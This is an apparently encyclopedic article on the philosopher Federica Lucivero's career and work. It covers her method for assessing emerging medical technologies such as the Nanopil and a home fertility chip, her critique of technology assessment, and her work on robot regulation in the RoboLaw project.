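# Federica Lucivero: career and work in the ethics of technology

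## Training, posts and collaborators

Federica Lucivero is an Italian philosopher of technology at the University of Oxford. She works on the ethics of digital tools and artificial intelligence in medicine, from online patient portals and wearable sensors to research on very large health datasets. Before that she wrote about the regulation of robots. Earlier still, she examined how to judge whether an emerging technology will be good to have when it exists mainly as prototypes, plans and promises. This question of method runs through much of her later work. She answers it most fully in *Ethical Assessments of Emerging Technologies* (2016), a book that grew out of her doctoral research.

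Federica Lucivero is Associate Professor in ethics of technology at the Ethox Centre, a bioethics centre within Oxford's department of population health (Big Data Institute, *Dr Federica Lucivero*). Her previous employer, King's College London, still lists her as a Senior Researcher in Ethics and Data on its own *Dr Federica Lucivero* page, which is out of date. Her current title dates from about the spring of 2024. The Ethox Centre announced, on an undated page, that "Mehrunisha and Federica" had both become associate professors in the university's latest round of academic titles. Mehrunisha Suleman's college, Green Templeton, reported her new title on 13 May 2024 in *Two new Associate Professors* (2024). Oxford Population Health was already using the title for Lucivero when it reported a fellowship that Edinburgh Innovations (2024) had announced on 7 May.

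### Pisa and Twente

Lucivero studied philosophy in Pisa, at the university and the Scuola Normale Superiore. She finished her master's degree in March 2007 with a thesis called "Brain-Machine Interfaces and Persons: ontological and ethical issues", according to *Federica Lucivero*, a profile from 4TU.Ethics and Technology, the ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities. A brain-machine interface links the nervous system to a device, letting a person, for example, move a cursor or an artificial limb with brain activity. Her thesis outlined a way for ethicists to monitor such devices during their development, considering how they might affect personal identity and autonomy.

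Lucivero chose that subject in the same year that the philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked ethicists for treating speculative technologies as if they were about to arrive. One of his examples was the debate on brain-computer interfaces. Four years later, Lucivero and two co-authors used his criticism as the starting point for an article.

She also worked as a trainee at the European Commission, in its directorate-general for research. Her profile gives no dates for the traineeship.

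She then moved to the University of Twente, in the Netherlands, for a doctorate in the philosophy department. She arrived in 2007 or 2008, judging by an undated interview in Twente's university paper, which gives her age as 27 and says she was two years into the job. The preface to her book gives her year of birth as 1982, which dates the interview to 2009 or 2010. She defended her thesis on 19 July 2012. The Dutch graduate school for science and technology studies lists it as *Molecular diagnostics*, with the subtitle "Towards a realistic form of ethical technology assessment". That may be the name of the research project, and the printed thesis could have a different title. Molecular diagnostics are tests that detect disease through molecules in the body, such as DNA or proteins.

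The two philosophers closest to this work were Tsjalling Swierstra, who had moved to Maastricht by 2011, and Marianne Boenink at Twente. Lucivero wrote the 2011 article on technological promises with them, and she thanks them first in the book for their intellectual and emotional support.

### Why study a technology before it reaches the market

Technology assessment (TA), the field named in that subtitle, studies a technology's likely effects on society to inform decisions about it. In Lucivero's account, the first TA offices wrote reports for policymakers and relied on experts in science, technology and economics. Critics then objected on democratic grounds that, since technology plays such a large part in citizens' lives, citizens should have a say in whether it is desirable.

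Technology assessment (TA) requires someone to decide which effects count as good. A new technology might make a country richer, its people healthier or daily life easier, and a gain in one of these can be a loss in another. Lucivero argues that TA has long made such judgements without discussing the values behind them, and has left moral argument to ethicists. She thinks ethics as institutions practise it discusses values openly but has little sociological understanding of the settings in which people will use a device. She returned to TA's unexamined values in *Making the invisible visible*, an article written with two TA scholars, Delvenne and van Oudheusden. They argue that the norms built into TA programmes often stay hidden, and that practitioners therefore overlook methodological, ethical and political issues.

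In *Assessing Expectations* (2011), Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink make a practical case for starting early. They argue that it is better to anticipate a development while it is still malleable, even though its future is uncertain. They cite David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the standard source for this dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it and change is expensive. Funding was also available for early work, because governments in richer countries had begun to set aside budgets for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of fields such as genomics and nanotechnology.

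Lucivero made the same case to the journalist Catherine Ann Lombard in the Twente interview, *Ethics is her reigning ethos*. If ethicists analyse a technology early, she said, "we can still change it or become better prepared" for its arrival on the market. According to Lombard, ethicists were only just starting to assess technologies at the initial research stage. Lucivero focused on expectations, meaning statements about what a future technology will do, which people often make to win support or funding. She thought ethicists should study these directly because they can steer research and development decisions long before there is a product. She also criticised the more futuristic expectations for describing new machines but leaving people's behaviour and values as they are today.

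Lucivero planned interviews and a continuing dialogue with researchers in Arizona and with engineers at MESA+, a research institute at Twente, who were building labs-on-a-chip (chips a few centimetres across that carry out laboratory analyses). She told Lombard that she and the scientists were equal partners, because scientists can change the course of development, while an ethicist can widen their view of the social consequences and make them more aware of their responsibility. In the book's acknowledgements she mentions long hours of conversation with members of the BIOS group at Twente and the Centre for Innovation in Medicine at Arizona State University, whose devices became her two case studies.

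It may be a problem for an ethicist to depend on the goodwill of the people she studies. Lucivero and colleagues discuss a related criticism from Nordmann, that ethicists who repeat developers' promises end up serving particular interest groups. They reply that ethicists can also test those promises in the laboratory, because researchers there discuss uncertainties that press releases leave out. This seems right, but it assumes that researchers will be as frank with a visiting philosopher as they are with each other.

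Lucivero helped to organise "Ethics on the Laboratory Floor", a two-day international workshop at Twente. According to Lombard, it was held because several scholars had views on how an ethicist might contribute while a product can still be changed, but there was no detailed method. One question for the meeting was what an ethicist specifically adds when scientists deliberate about their research choices. Lucivero told Lombard that the final goal of her doctorate was a methodology for other ethicists to use.

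By the time she wrote the book, Lucivero had a further argument, that it makes sense to examine expectations about a technology now, whether or not it ever arrives, because they already shape decisions. Politicians fund research because of what they expect a technology to do, hospital managers reorganise services for the same reason, and patients turn down one treatment in the hope of another. In the preface she asks whether thinking about the effects of word processing thirty years earlier would have spared office workers repetitive strain injury, or helped managers to see how writing and working were about to change. She declines to answer, since nobody can rerun history, and her argument doesn't depend on the answer. It is a stronger argument than the one about malleability, because it would hold even if no ethicist ever changed a design.

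Two quotations hint at the shift. Lucivero posed for the Twente paper with a photograph of Karl Marx and said that philosophers need to change the world as well as interpret it. The book's epigraph is from Günther Anders, who reversed Marx's line by saying that the world changes anyway, mostly beyond our control, and that the task is to interpret the change in order to lead it.

### Tilburg, London and Oxford

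In her 4TU.Ethics and Technology profile, Lucivero lists the technologies she has studied as brain-computer interfaces, molecular diagnostics, robots and "currently" digital and mobile health. She studied robots at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society, also in the Netherlands. Her profiles at Oxford, King's and 4TU give no dates for this post, but it must fall between the end of her doctoral work and 2015. In this period she worked on RoboLaw, which CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes as a European project on the legal and ethical implications of new robotic technologies. Her main collaborator from Tilburg was Ronald Leenes, who works on the regulation of technology. *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017), a later article on how to regulate robots, has six authors, with Leenes listed first and Lucivero last.

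By 2015 Lucivero was at King's College London, in the Department of Social Science, Health and Medicine. There is no published start date, but her book gives King's as her address, and its preface counts 33 years from 1982, which dates it to 2015. She singles out one King's colleague, Barbara Prainsack, a social scientist of medicine, for her support in the last phases before the book's publication.

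Lucivero moved to Oxford between then and April 2019, when *Making the invisible visible* was published and listed her affiliation as the Ethox Centre. She remains connected to King's as co-director of its SHADE research hub, which studies how to balance digital and AI-enabled health care against the health of the planet.

That interest dates from 2017, when she began researching the environmental impact of big data. In PARIS-DE's *Dr Federica Lucivero* she recalls her surprise at how little the literature on the ethics of data and computing covered the subject. With Gabrielle Samuel, her partner in this work, she developed a research programme on the environmental sustainability of digital technologies. They won a grant from the British Academy and the Leverhulme Trust for an exploratory study, and in May 2020 they ran a workshop on "digital pollution". The computing project PARIS-DE grew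 out of that workshop, and SHARE, a project at King's on sustainable health research, continues the theme.

At Ethox, Lucivero works with Angeliki Kerasidou, whom the Ethox Centre lists as Associate Professor in Bioethics. They co-wrote a 2025 article on how research ethics committees and similar bodies should adapt to AI research. Both belong to the programme described in the Ethox Centre's *AI Ethics and Health*, as does Charalampia Kerasidou, a different researcher. Lucivero now usually writes with others. All four recent publications on her Big Data Institute profile have someone else as first author, so not every view in them can be attributed to her in particular.

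Lucivero's May 2024 fellowship took her back to the problem she had started with at Twente. She was one of 17 fellows of Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a British programme that pairs researchers from the arts and humanities with outside organisations. Her partner is the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. The project is called "Anticipating Today", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures*. Oxford Population Health says it aims to develop and pilot tools that help policymakers think ahead about the wider effects of new AI systems, and that artists and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics are to help design the tools.

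Lucivero's audience has changed since Twente, from engineers in the lab to people who write policy. She observes that developers often push AI applications into the market, with consequences for entire sectors. The original argument relied on an early period when a technology is still easy to shape, and that period must be much shorter for these applications. She still holds, as she did in the book, that foresight is "more than a predictive exercise".

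### Health studies, teaching and committees

Several of her projects are less closely related to these lines of work. The largest medical project among them is RADAR-AD, a study that aimed to identify and validate digital biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. A digital biomarker is a sign of health or illness that a device such as a phone or wearable sensor can detect, for instance a change in how someone walks or sleeps. The Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the pharmaceutical industry, funded the study, and Lucivero led the ethics work.

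She also led the Italian arm of Solidarity in Pandemic, a large qualitative study that compared nine European countries and followed changes over time. The Big Data Institute records her membership of a European working group tasked with drafting guidelines for assessing the quality of health apps. She has also served on the Lombardy region's forum for research and innovation, and she advises several international research projects on ethics.

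At Oxford she sits on the Interdivisional Research Ethics Committee and directs an ethics forum for the Big Data Institute and its parent department. According to her description for PARIS-DE, an earlier version of the forum met every two months and invited scientists who work with big data to talk about the ethical problems they run into. She also convenes a series of conversations on data and sustainability. The speakers in July 2023 included Michael Inouye of Cambridge, on the hidden costs of scientific computing, according to the university's events calendar, OxTalks. In January 2026 she organised a meeting on tools for making health research environmentally sustainable.

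Her teaching covers the same subjects. She co-leads the ethics module for doctoral students in health data science, teaches on the master's course in global health science and epidemiology, and supervises doctoral projects on data-driven technologies in medicine. One of her students, Vittoria Porta, studies what happens when police forces repurpose AI tools for infectious disease surveillance. The Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law's page *Vittoria Porta* lists Michael Parker, the director of Ethox, and Stephanie Johnson as the other supervisors.

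## Judging promises about technologies that do not yet exist

Ethicists can assess a finished product by looking at who uses it and what happens to them, but for an emerging technology they have only expectations. Lucivero uses an example in her book to explain why these are weak evidence. Suppose she tells her editor that she expects to finish the book in a few months. She believes this is possible because she has written enough chapters, but she also wants it to happen, and she may be saying it to prepare the editor for the manuscript. Nobody could judge the book's value from that statement. Engineers who announce a new medical chip also believe in it, want it to succeed and need something from their listeners, often money.

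In their 2011 article, Lucivero and colleagues add that non-experts find such expectations hard to check, and that most prove false or incomplete. Once a device leaves the laboratory, it does either more or less than its makers expected.

### From reality checks to plausibility

Nordmann called the error in the debate on brain-computer interfaces the "if and then" fallacy. An ethicist supposes that such interfaces might become widespread, then treats this as certain and discusses what they would do to human nature, without asking whether anyone can build them. Nordmann thought this drew attention away from more pressing problems. It also helped to turn promises made for strategic reasons into expectations that everyone shares.

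Nordmann proposed two remedies in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), written with Arie Rip, who had helped develop a form of technology assessment that brings in stakeholders while a device is still in development. They argued that ethicists should discuss specific devices instead of nanotechnology in general, and that before making any ethical judgement they should carry out "reality checks", tracing where an expectation comes from and who is accountable for it. Nordmann had already asked ethicists to separate what the laws of nature permit from what people can build.

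Lucivero and colleagues accept the first remedy but find the second difficult because nobody can check a statement about the future against reality. People who have to judge it now can't wait to learn whether it is true, which may only become clear later, if at all. Lucivero and colleagues therefore draw on the study of rhetoric and ask whether a claim is plausible, which an ethicist can investigate today. A claim is plausible if a particular audience, with the knowledge it has, can make sense of it and finds it convincing.

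Treating expectations as attempts to persuade also makes it easier to see the different claims they contain. A typical announcement contains claims about how the device works, how people will use it, and what problem it will solve. Checking whether the technology is possible tests only the first. This criticism is a little unfair to Nordmann and Rip, who had more than engineering in mind. *From Nano to Quantum* (2025), which revisits the debate, quotes their warning that what benefits an individual "will not automatically benefit the whole of society". The 2011 article adds a way of examining the other two claims.

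### The fertility chip

The article's main example is a chip for testing sperm at home, which the University of Twente announced in February 2010. According to the university, more than 10,000 Dutch couples a year sought help because they could not conceive. Sperm analysis, usually the first step, had to be done in a specialised laboratory and often repeated two to five times. The university expected a home test to be less awkward for men, give a more reliable diagnosis and lower costs for health insurers.

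**Feasibility.** In the chip, the sample flows through a narrow channel fitted with electrodes. When a cell passes the electrodes, the electrical resistance changes briefly, producing a peak in the signal. Counting the peaks for a known volume of fluid gives the number of sperm per millilitre. The count is useful only if it excludes other particles, so the researcher Segerink added tiny beads to the fluid and found that the method could tell them from sperm.

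Lucivero and colleagues give two reasons for looking beyond the public announcement. Many past claims of this kind have not come true, and scientists who speak in public adapt what they say to their audience and may be seeking funding. The ethicist should therefore ask who is speaking, to whom and for what purpose, and then compare the public claim with what researchers discuss in the laboratory.

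There were many doubts about the fertility chip. The researchers had to measure an electrical disturbance in a tiny quantity of fluid and fit the sensor into a device that an untrained person could use. Specialists disagreed about the reference values for semen quality. Concentration is only one sign of fertility, and the team did not yet know whether a chip could measure the movement or shape of sperm. The announcement had promised a more reliable diagnosis, but the researchers themselves did not think the chip was accurate enough to replace the decisive laboratory tests or to give a result from a single measurement.

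**Usability.** Every design contains assumptions about who will use the device, where and how. Sociologists of technology call these assumptions the device's script, or its "fictive script" if the device is still only a plan. In the script for the fertility chip, a man tests himself privately at home, but the device tells him only that the test has worked, and he depends on a gynaecologist to give him the result in person. The script also assumes that there is a way to get the chip to him, that he will repeat the test correctly, and that the gynaecologist will rely on a measurement she did not supervise.

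The ethicist's task is to write out the imagined use in detail and discuss it with gynaecologists, nurses, GPs, clinical chemists and patients, who know the existing practice better than the engineers do. These practitioners and patients may reject part of the script, or point out that it would work only if clinics reorganised their testing. They might also suggest another use, such as testing the fertility of bulls before a sale, which the article mentions.

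**Desirability.** Hardly anyone objects to privacy, comfort or lower costs in general terms. Lucivero and colleagues look for the disagreements these terms hide. Engineers may value the chip for its accuracy and patients for its portability, while doctors want to keep control over the result. A patient could claim the freedom to skip the gynaecologist, and the gynaecologist could reply that she is responsible for the quality of the test. The history of similar debates suggests further disputes, such as whether the chip would bring medicine too far into everyday life.

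Smaller effects on daily routines also count. The authors call these "soft impacts", and they ask whether a device is still user-friendly if a man has to test himself constantly for a month and then wait for the result. His partner's feelings may also change, which could affect how he uses the chip.

### Too speculative and too conservative

The last part of the desirability step concerns techno-moral change, the change in people's norms and values that accompanies a new technology. The article's best example is the contraceptive pill. By separating sex from procreation, it contributed to the emancipation of women and removed one of the main grounds on which people had condemned homosexuality. Mobile phones changed what people mean by privacy and by being available. Lucivero and colleagues conclude that people should expect such change, and that judging a future device by present morality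 is "unduly conservative".

Their main finding is that claims about a technology's feasibility, and to a lesser extent its usability, tend to be too speculative, while claims about its desirability tend not to be speculative enough. Claims about desirability describe a transformed world in which health, safety and privacy still mean what they mean now. An ethicist therefore needs to be sceptical about what the device will do and to imagine how moral values might change.

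This sharp observation explains why a reality check would not be enough even if someone could carry one out, but the evidence for it is thin. The authors quote two public statements, both about medical diagnostics, and their historical examples are all cases in which morality did change. They do not look for technologies that left people's values largely unchanged. The observation is useful for deciding where to look for mistakes, but it has not been shown to hold for expectations in general.

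If today's norms are too conservative for judging the fertility chip, it is also unclear which norms should replace them. Future norms do not exist yet, and the chip itself may help to produce them, so people could approve a bad technology because of values it helped create. The paper does not choose a standard. It proposes that the ethicist bring possible moral changes into the discussion and leave the judgement to the participants. In her book, Lucivero defends this division of labour with pragmatist ethics, which treats moral principles as open to revision when people meet new problems. The position is consistent, but the method alone cannot determine whether the chip should be built.

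### The Nanopil

The 2011 article described its contribution as a set of tools rather than a full methodology. In the book, Lucivero turns the tools into a three-step procedure, which she calls plausibility assessment, and applies it over three chapters to the Nanopil, a device that people would swallow to screen for bowel cancer. As *Responsible healthcare innovation* (Fisher, Boenink and colleagues, 2012) explains, nanowires in the pill would detect altered DNA that indicates a tumour in the colon, and the pill would send the result to the doctor's or the patient's mobile phone.

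Between 2009 and 2011 the Nanopil appeared on television, in national newspapers and in a children's book. Lucivero interviewed its developers and observed them in their laboratory, where she explored alternative designs and the conditions under which each component would work. This let her rule out some of the scenarios in circulation and add detail to the rest. She then compared how the developers imagined it would be used with existing screening practice.

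In the third step, she assesses desirability by asking how likely the pill is to promote the values that people claim for it and how desirable those values are. She also asks how likely a technology is to bring about the promised benefit at all. Supporters of the Nanopil appealed to autonomy, care, comfort and efficiency as if everyone shared these values and they were all compatible, but design choices can favour one over another. For example, if the result goes to the patient's phone, the patient learns it first, possibly with no one there to explain it.

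Lucivero also wrote three vignettes about life with the pill, which she included in a later chapter of the book, *Scenarios as “Grounded Explorations”* (2016). In the first, 22-year-old Nya has to drink litres of laxative for the pill to work. She would rather collect a stool sample, as people used to, and refuses to finish the drink. She says that if the pill then fails, the doctors will think she is fine and leave her alone. In the second, Mr Watson is driving to fetch his children from school when his phone vibrates with his result, and he hits the car in front.

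In the third and most interesting vignette, Mr Smit took the pill two years ago, heard nothing and assumed he was healthy. He now has advanced cancer, and his doctor tells him he was negligent for never asking about the missing result. Autonomy began as a benefit for the patient, but here it has become a duty that a doctor can blame him for neglecting. The vignette makes techno-moral change much easier to grasp than the general argument does.

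### Immunosignatures

To find out whether the method works elsewhere, Lucivero applied it to a second technology, at Arizona State University. In *Expecting Diagnostics, Diagnosing Expectations* (2016) she starts from the motto of the university's spin-off company, "A world without patients". According to Fisher and colleagues, who include Neal Woodbury, one of the technology's developers, a technician dilutes a drop of blood and puts it on a surface carrying thousands of peptides, short chains of the building blocks of proteins. Antibodies in the blood stick to some of the peptides, and the resulting pattern is the person's immunosignature.

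Most blood tests look for one marker of one disease. This one uses peptide sequences produced by a random number generator, none of which corresponds to a particular disease. The developers want to monitor health in general, so they look for changes in the whole pattern. People could send in their blood by post, dried on filter paper.

Lucivero wrote long scenarios for two quite different kinds of medicine that the same test could serve. In the first, people monitor themselves without a doctor. They compare their signatures on a website, and some smokers form a group to help each other quit. A 19-year-old ends up in a coma after living on fruit to see how her signature would change. Years later, California offers poorer residents public health cover if they test themselves every week, and a woman who ignored a warning has to pay for her own cancer surgery. Woodbury appears under his own name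 in an invented interview.

In the second scenario, doctors stay in charge and use the test to diagnose valley fever, a fungal lung disease common in Arizona. Many patients get treatment sooner. But one man takes drugs for valley fever for a year while a lung cancer grows, and his wife wants to know whether the laboratory or the doctor is responsible. Later, a hospital uses the test to monitor cancer patients at home. One of them, afraid of another operation, stops collecting samples and dies, and the hospital responds that it had respected his autonomy.

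These stories are specific enough to dispute. A developer could fairly complain that the Nanopil vignettes are one-sided, since the pill causes trouble in all three and helps nobody. The Immunosignatures scenarios are more balanced because they include people who benefit from the test, as well as officials and companies that defend it.

### The two workshops

Lucivero held a pilot workshop with the developers of each device. She wanted to stimulate their moral imagination so that they would discuss ideas of the good as well as technical or commercial problems. She took the vignette format from an earlier Dutch project, part of a national programme of public dialogue on nanotechnology.

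In the book's preface, Lucivero says the workshops showed both "opportunities and limits" of these tools. The workshops were small trials, and she is careful about comparing them. She notes that a thorough comparison would have to account for the different visions behind the two devices, the participants' academic backgrounds, and Dutch and American approaches to ethical issues. The materials also differed, with long scenarios for one device and short vignettes for the other, so it would have been very hard to explain any difference in how well the discussions went.

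A bigger limitation is that the workshops were for developers, who are only one of the groups that would take part in the democratic deliberation the book aims to improve. A session with them can show whether a story gets engineers talking about values, but not how patients, doctors or taxpayers would respond to it, or whether the engineers would give way to those groups.

### Plausible to whom?

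Lucivero and colleagues themselves raise an objection to defining plausibility by what convinces an audience. Lay people may accept a claim that experts find absurd, and experts disagree with one another, so it is unclear what entitles an ethicist to call one claim too futuristic and another too conservative.

They answer that she can compare audiences and find out what each takes for granted. Lay people may struggle to judge whether the fertility chip can work, and an engineer may know little about how clinics run. Possibly neither has thought about how earlier technologies changed morals. The authors therefore propose broadening the discussion in two ways. "Horizontal" broadening brings in more people and sources of information. "Vertical" broadening brings in history, including failed promises and devices that people used in unplanned ways. They admit that history cannot prove a claim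 about the future, but they think it can correct a one-sided view.

The answer works best for the historical half. What happened to earlier technologies does not depend on the audience, so it gives the ethicist some independent evidence. But relying on this evidence brings plausibility close to ordinary likelihood, and in the book Lucivero does ask how "likely" the Nanopil is to promote the expected values. Bringing in more people helps less with the objection. A larger audience will catch mistakes that a smaller one misses, but plausibility will still depend on the audience, and somebody has to decide who belongs to it.

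The authors were right that they could not use hindsight in 2011, but enough time has now passed to test their method more directly by comparing the original assessments of the fertility chip, the Nanopil and Immunosignatures with what became of the three devices. This comparison would help to show whether the method identifies weak promises any better than a well-informed sceptic could without it.

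### The values of the assessors

The question of who gets invited comes up again in *Making the invisible visible* (2019), where Lucivero and colleagues distinguish two kinds of values built into TA itself. "Meta-normativity" is the ideal behind TA as a whole, that including more people leads to better decisions and a better society. "In-normativity" covers the values that participants and organisers bring to a particular exercise.

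Organisers choose the participants and control how they interact, and both can distort the result if nobody discusses them. Organisers often ask citizens about values but do not invite them to question how experts selected and presented the facts. Discussion of start-up firms and regulation has dominated some stakeholder workshops. Lay participants do talk about what makes a good life, but organisers have rarely turned their views into plans for action. These criticisms also apply to plausibility assessment, which relies on workshops for its second step and on the ethicist's choice of stories for much of its third.

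Lucivero and colleagues recommend that practitioners of technology assessment (TA) show how participants negotiate the terms on which they take part, and stop assuming that deliberation by itself improves decisions. Practitioners should also examine their own ideal of good decision-making and let everyone involved debate the rules and biases of the discussion. Lucivero and colleagues argue that TA cannot be neutral, because evaluating a technology means taking a position on it.

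Even so, they leave open whether a TA report should recommend a position or only set out the positions people hold, and how much weight ethical arguments should have against, for example, an economic assessment. A government deciding whether to pay for the Nanopil in a national screening programme would need to answer both questions.

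## Robots and the law

While at Tilburg, Lucivero worked on RoboLaw, which according to Leenes and colleagues was the first project entirely about law and robotics to be funded by the European Commission's research programmes. There she took up the problem that legislators often have to set rules for a technology before anyone has much experience of using it, and can't leave the matter open as people can in a workshop.

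### RoboLaw and its guidelines

RoboLaw began in 2012. Its researchers asked whether existing law could cope with the spread of robots, and how robots were affecting people's norms and values. The Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa coordinated the work, with partners at Tilburg University, the University of Reading and Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. In *Robot jurisprudence*, Siegel (2014) puts the budget at €1.9 million, including €1.4 million from the European Commission.

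Andrea Bertolini, who teaches private law in Pisa, explained the project's method in Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014). He thought the law already covers robots, so it was a mistake to ask whether to regulate them. If someone invented a time machine tomorrow and the first traveller never came back, the traveller's spouse could sue the inventors, and a judge would have to decide the case under some existing rule. Bertolini thought the useful question was what the existing rules encourage people to do, and whether different rules would work better.

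The team studied automated cars, surgical robots, robotic prostheses and care robots one at a time. They did not try to write a single code for all robots, because a vacuum cleaner and an artificial arm raise different problems. For each application, engineers first explained how the technology works. The team then examined the ethical issues and existing law, and ended with recommendations for legislators. The choice of cases depended partly on the project engineers' expertise, which is one reason the guidelines leave out drones.

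The Tilburg researchers studied the automated car. They concluded that safety matters but may not always come first, because people also value privacy, equality, freedom and the pleasure of driving. They thought product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, could well discourage companies from introducing these cars. They suggested that insurance could soften this effect, and thought Sweden's system, in which injured people claim from their own side's insurer, deserved serious consideration.

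The consortium released its *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* on 22 September 2014 and presented them two days later at a legal affairs session of the European Parliament, according to Live Science's *Robot Laws*. Bertolini and Palmerini (2014) wrote *Regulating Robotics* at the request of the Parliament's legal affairs committee.

It is hard to tell how much of the project was Lucivero's work. CORDIS lists her and Anton Vedder as co-editors of *Beyond Therapy v. Enhancement?*, a volume about the line between restoring human abilities and improving on them, which came out of a Tilburg workshop in November 2012. The project's method of ethical analysis closely resembles the one in her book. It favours specific contexts over general principles, includes a broad range of stakeholders and is meant to uncover the values in a device's design. But CORDIS lists no author for the method, and Leenes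 and colleagues credit the guidelines' chapter on self-driving cars to Maurice Schellekens. Her views on robots are easier to find in two articles she co-wrote, one with Leenes and one with five others.

### Laws on, by and in robots

Leenes and Lucivero begin *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots* (2015) with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, science-fiction rules that start with a ban on harming humans. The laws have shaped how people imagine a future full of robots, but roboticists have mostly ignored them and worked on more practical problems, such as how a machine moves around and avoids obstacles. A hospital robot that does this well might still interrupt a mourning family. Leenes and Lucivero see a vast gap between discussions of Asimov's laws and discussions of these practical problems.

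They distinguish regulation on robots, by robots and in robots. A safety standard that a manufacturer must meet is regulation on robots. A care robot that stops its user from doing something dangerous is an example of regulation by robots. Regulation in robots means building a norm into the machine's software, such as programming an automated car to stop at red lights. The distinction helps to show whether a rule is meant to change a person's behaviour or a machine's.

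Leenes and Lucivero argue that robots working among people have a kind of artificial agency, so designers and regulators need to make the robots' behaviour comply with legal norms. They propose building this compliance into the robot's design, and they develop the idea using the example of the automated car. Designing a robot to follow legal norms does not make it legally responsible. In the later article, Leenes and colleagues define regulation as an intentional attempt to influence people, and they identify its targets as those who design, build or work with robots.

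Leenes and colleagues discuss a draft report from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. According to the draft, Asimov's laws apply to designers, producers and operators because nobody can convert those laws into machine code. Parliament kept this reasoning in the final text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Leenes and colleagues are unsure whether the committee meant that only Asimov's laws can't be converted or that legal norms in general can't be. They reject the broader claim because a street-cleaning robot or an automated car has to follow traffic law.

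However, a fixed rule would not be enough. A car hard-coded to drive on the right could not enter Britain. Laws differ between countries and change over time, so the car must be able to switch to another set of rules.

The example makes the problem look easier than it is. The rule on which side to drive on is about as clear as a legal rule can be, and a car could look it up at the border. It is much harder to program a duty to drive with reasonable care, or to decide when a car may cross a solid line to get around a fallen cyclist. The example shows that designers must plan for variation, but not that they can put most of the law into software.

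### Five dimensions and four dilemmas

The article by all six authors started as RoboLaw's closing paper. CORDIS expected it to appear in 2015, but it came out in March 2017, a few weeks after the Parliament had voted. The authors describe robots along five dimensions:

- **Nature:** what the robot is made of, including whether it is physical or virtual
- **Autonomy:** how far it works without human control
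- **Task:** what it does
- **Operative environment:** where people use it
- **Human-robot interaction:** what relationship it has with people

These dimensions help to compare robots but do not determine what counts as one. Leenes and colleagues use programmability as the criterion, meaning that an object can be given instructions and carry them out. This covers the da Vinci surgical system, which a surgeon controls from a console, because software translates the surgeon's hand movements. It also covers traffic lights, which South Africans call robots. A definition this broad is not much use to a legislator, and Leenes and colleagues conclude that different robots need different rules.

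They then set out four dilemmas and pair each with one of the means of regulation that the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig identified. One of these, which he calls "code", includes the design of physical things as well as software.

| Means of regulation | Dilemma | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Keeping up with technology while keeping the law certain | Surgical robots, prostheses |
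| Market | Encouraging innovation while protecting people | Liability for cars and prostheses |
| Social norms | Following prevailing norms or trying to change them | Care robots, driverless cars |
| Code | Making rules effective without losing legitimacy | Privacy in care robots and drones |

The dilemma about law comes from the choice of wording. A law that protects the "secrecy of communication" still works when people move from letters to email, while one that protects the "secrecy of the post" does not. But it is less clear what the broader phrase covers. Some robots raise a problem beyond wording because they are hard to classify. If a prosthesis connects to the nervous system and its wearer can't take it off, it is unclear whether police who want to search it are dealing with an object or a body. Leenes and colleagues argue that legislators then have to ask what they originally wanted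 to protect.

They argue that strict liability could stop companies from developing useful robots. The maker of an artificial hand, for example, can't predict whether it will fail while holding a glass or a steering wheel. Their main evidence that manufacturers can safely face fewer lawsuits is that the number of accidents fell after a 1994 American law protected aircraft makers. They attribute the fall to users, who invested more in safety. That makes the law a weak precedent for driverless cars, whose passengers have very little control over safety.

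### Care robots and human autonomy

Regulators may want to promote robots for their safety or efficiency while the public sees them as a threat. Leenes and colleagues think that books and films influence these attitudes, and they contrast Japan, where they say Shinto beliefs lead people to see robots as helpers, with Western countries, where people grew up with *Frankenstein*. They cite a magazine article and a workshop paper for this, and add that opinion within each culture is also divided. They mention in a footnote, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), that a robot or a superintelligence would not necessarily share human values, but they do not develop the point.

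They examine autonomy more closely than any other value and divide it into two parts. Negative autonomy is freedom from interference with a person's body, mind or privacy. Positive autonomy is the ability to make a meaningful choice, which requires information, the mental capacity to decide and the chance to reflect.

A care robot that monitors an older woman at home might turn off a cooker she has left on. This protects her but also overrules her, and the authors take seriously the worry that the same reasoning could lead to robots keeping people indoors for their own safety. But constant monitoring might also make her more willing to go out, since she knows that help will come if something goes wrong. Driverless cars have similarly mixed effects, since they take some freedom from people who love driving and give it to blind people who could never drive.

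The article's best example is a smart home for a man with dementia. If he left the cooker or the taps on for some time, the system turned them off, but he could override it. The designers had consulted him and adapted the system to his needs. Leenes and colleagues conclude that people who introduce robots should first find out which values are at stake. Lucivero had similarly argued that technology assessors should make hidden values explicit.

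The override is a good solution because it deals with the most likely danger, forgetfulness, and leaves the man in charge when he really wants the cooker on. But it relies on his ability to judge when to use it. Dementia gets worse, and at some point someone will have to decide whether to remove the override. Positive autonomy, as the authors define it, requires the mental capacity to make a deliberate decision, so the man could lose part of his autonomy before anyone changes the system. Consultation would not settle what to do then, especially if he and his family disagreed.

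The example also does not answer the original question of whether regulators should follow social norms or try to change them. The authors recommend understanding where the norms come from, discussing the values involved and, where relevant, correcting views that rest on "confused debates". This gives regulators a lot of discretion, since an official who wants more care robots could easily describe public resistance as confusion.

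### Rules that enforce themselves

Techno-regulation means steering people's behaviour by building a rule into a technology, so that the rule is hard or impossible to break. A driver can ignore a speed limit on a sign, but not one that the car enforces. This makes techno-regulation very effective, and Leenes and colleagues ask whether it is also legitimate.

One problem is who makes the rules built into robots. The film industry divided the world into regions and designed DVD players so that a disc from one region would not play in another, without consulting the people who bought the players. Traffic rules in an automated car have a better claim to obedience, because a democratic legislature passed them. Many rules in robots will be more like the DVD codes, since designers will write them without consulting the people affected. In one hypothetical case, an insurance company owns its customers'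 care robots and programs them to push a lifestyle the company approves of.

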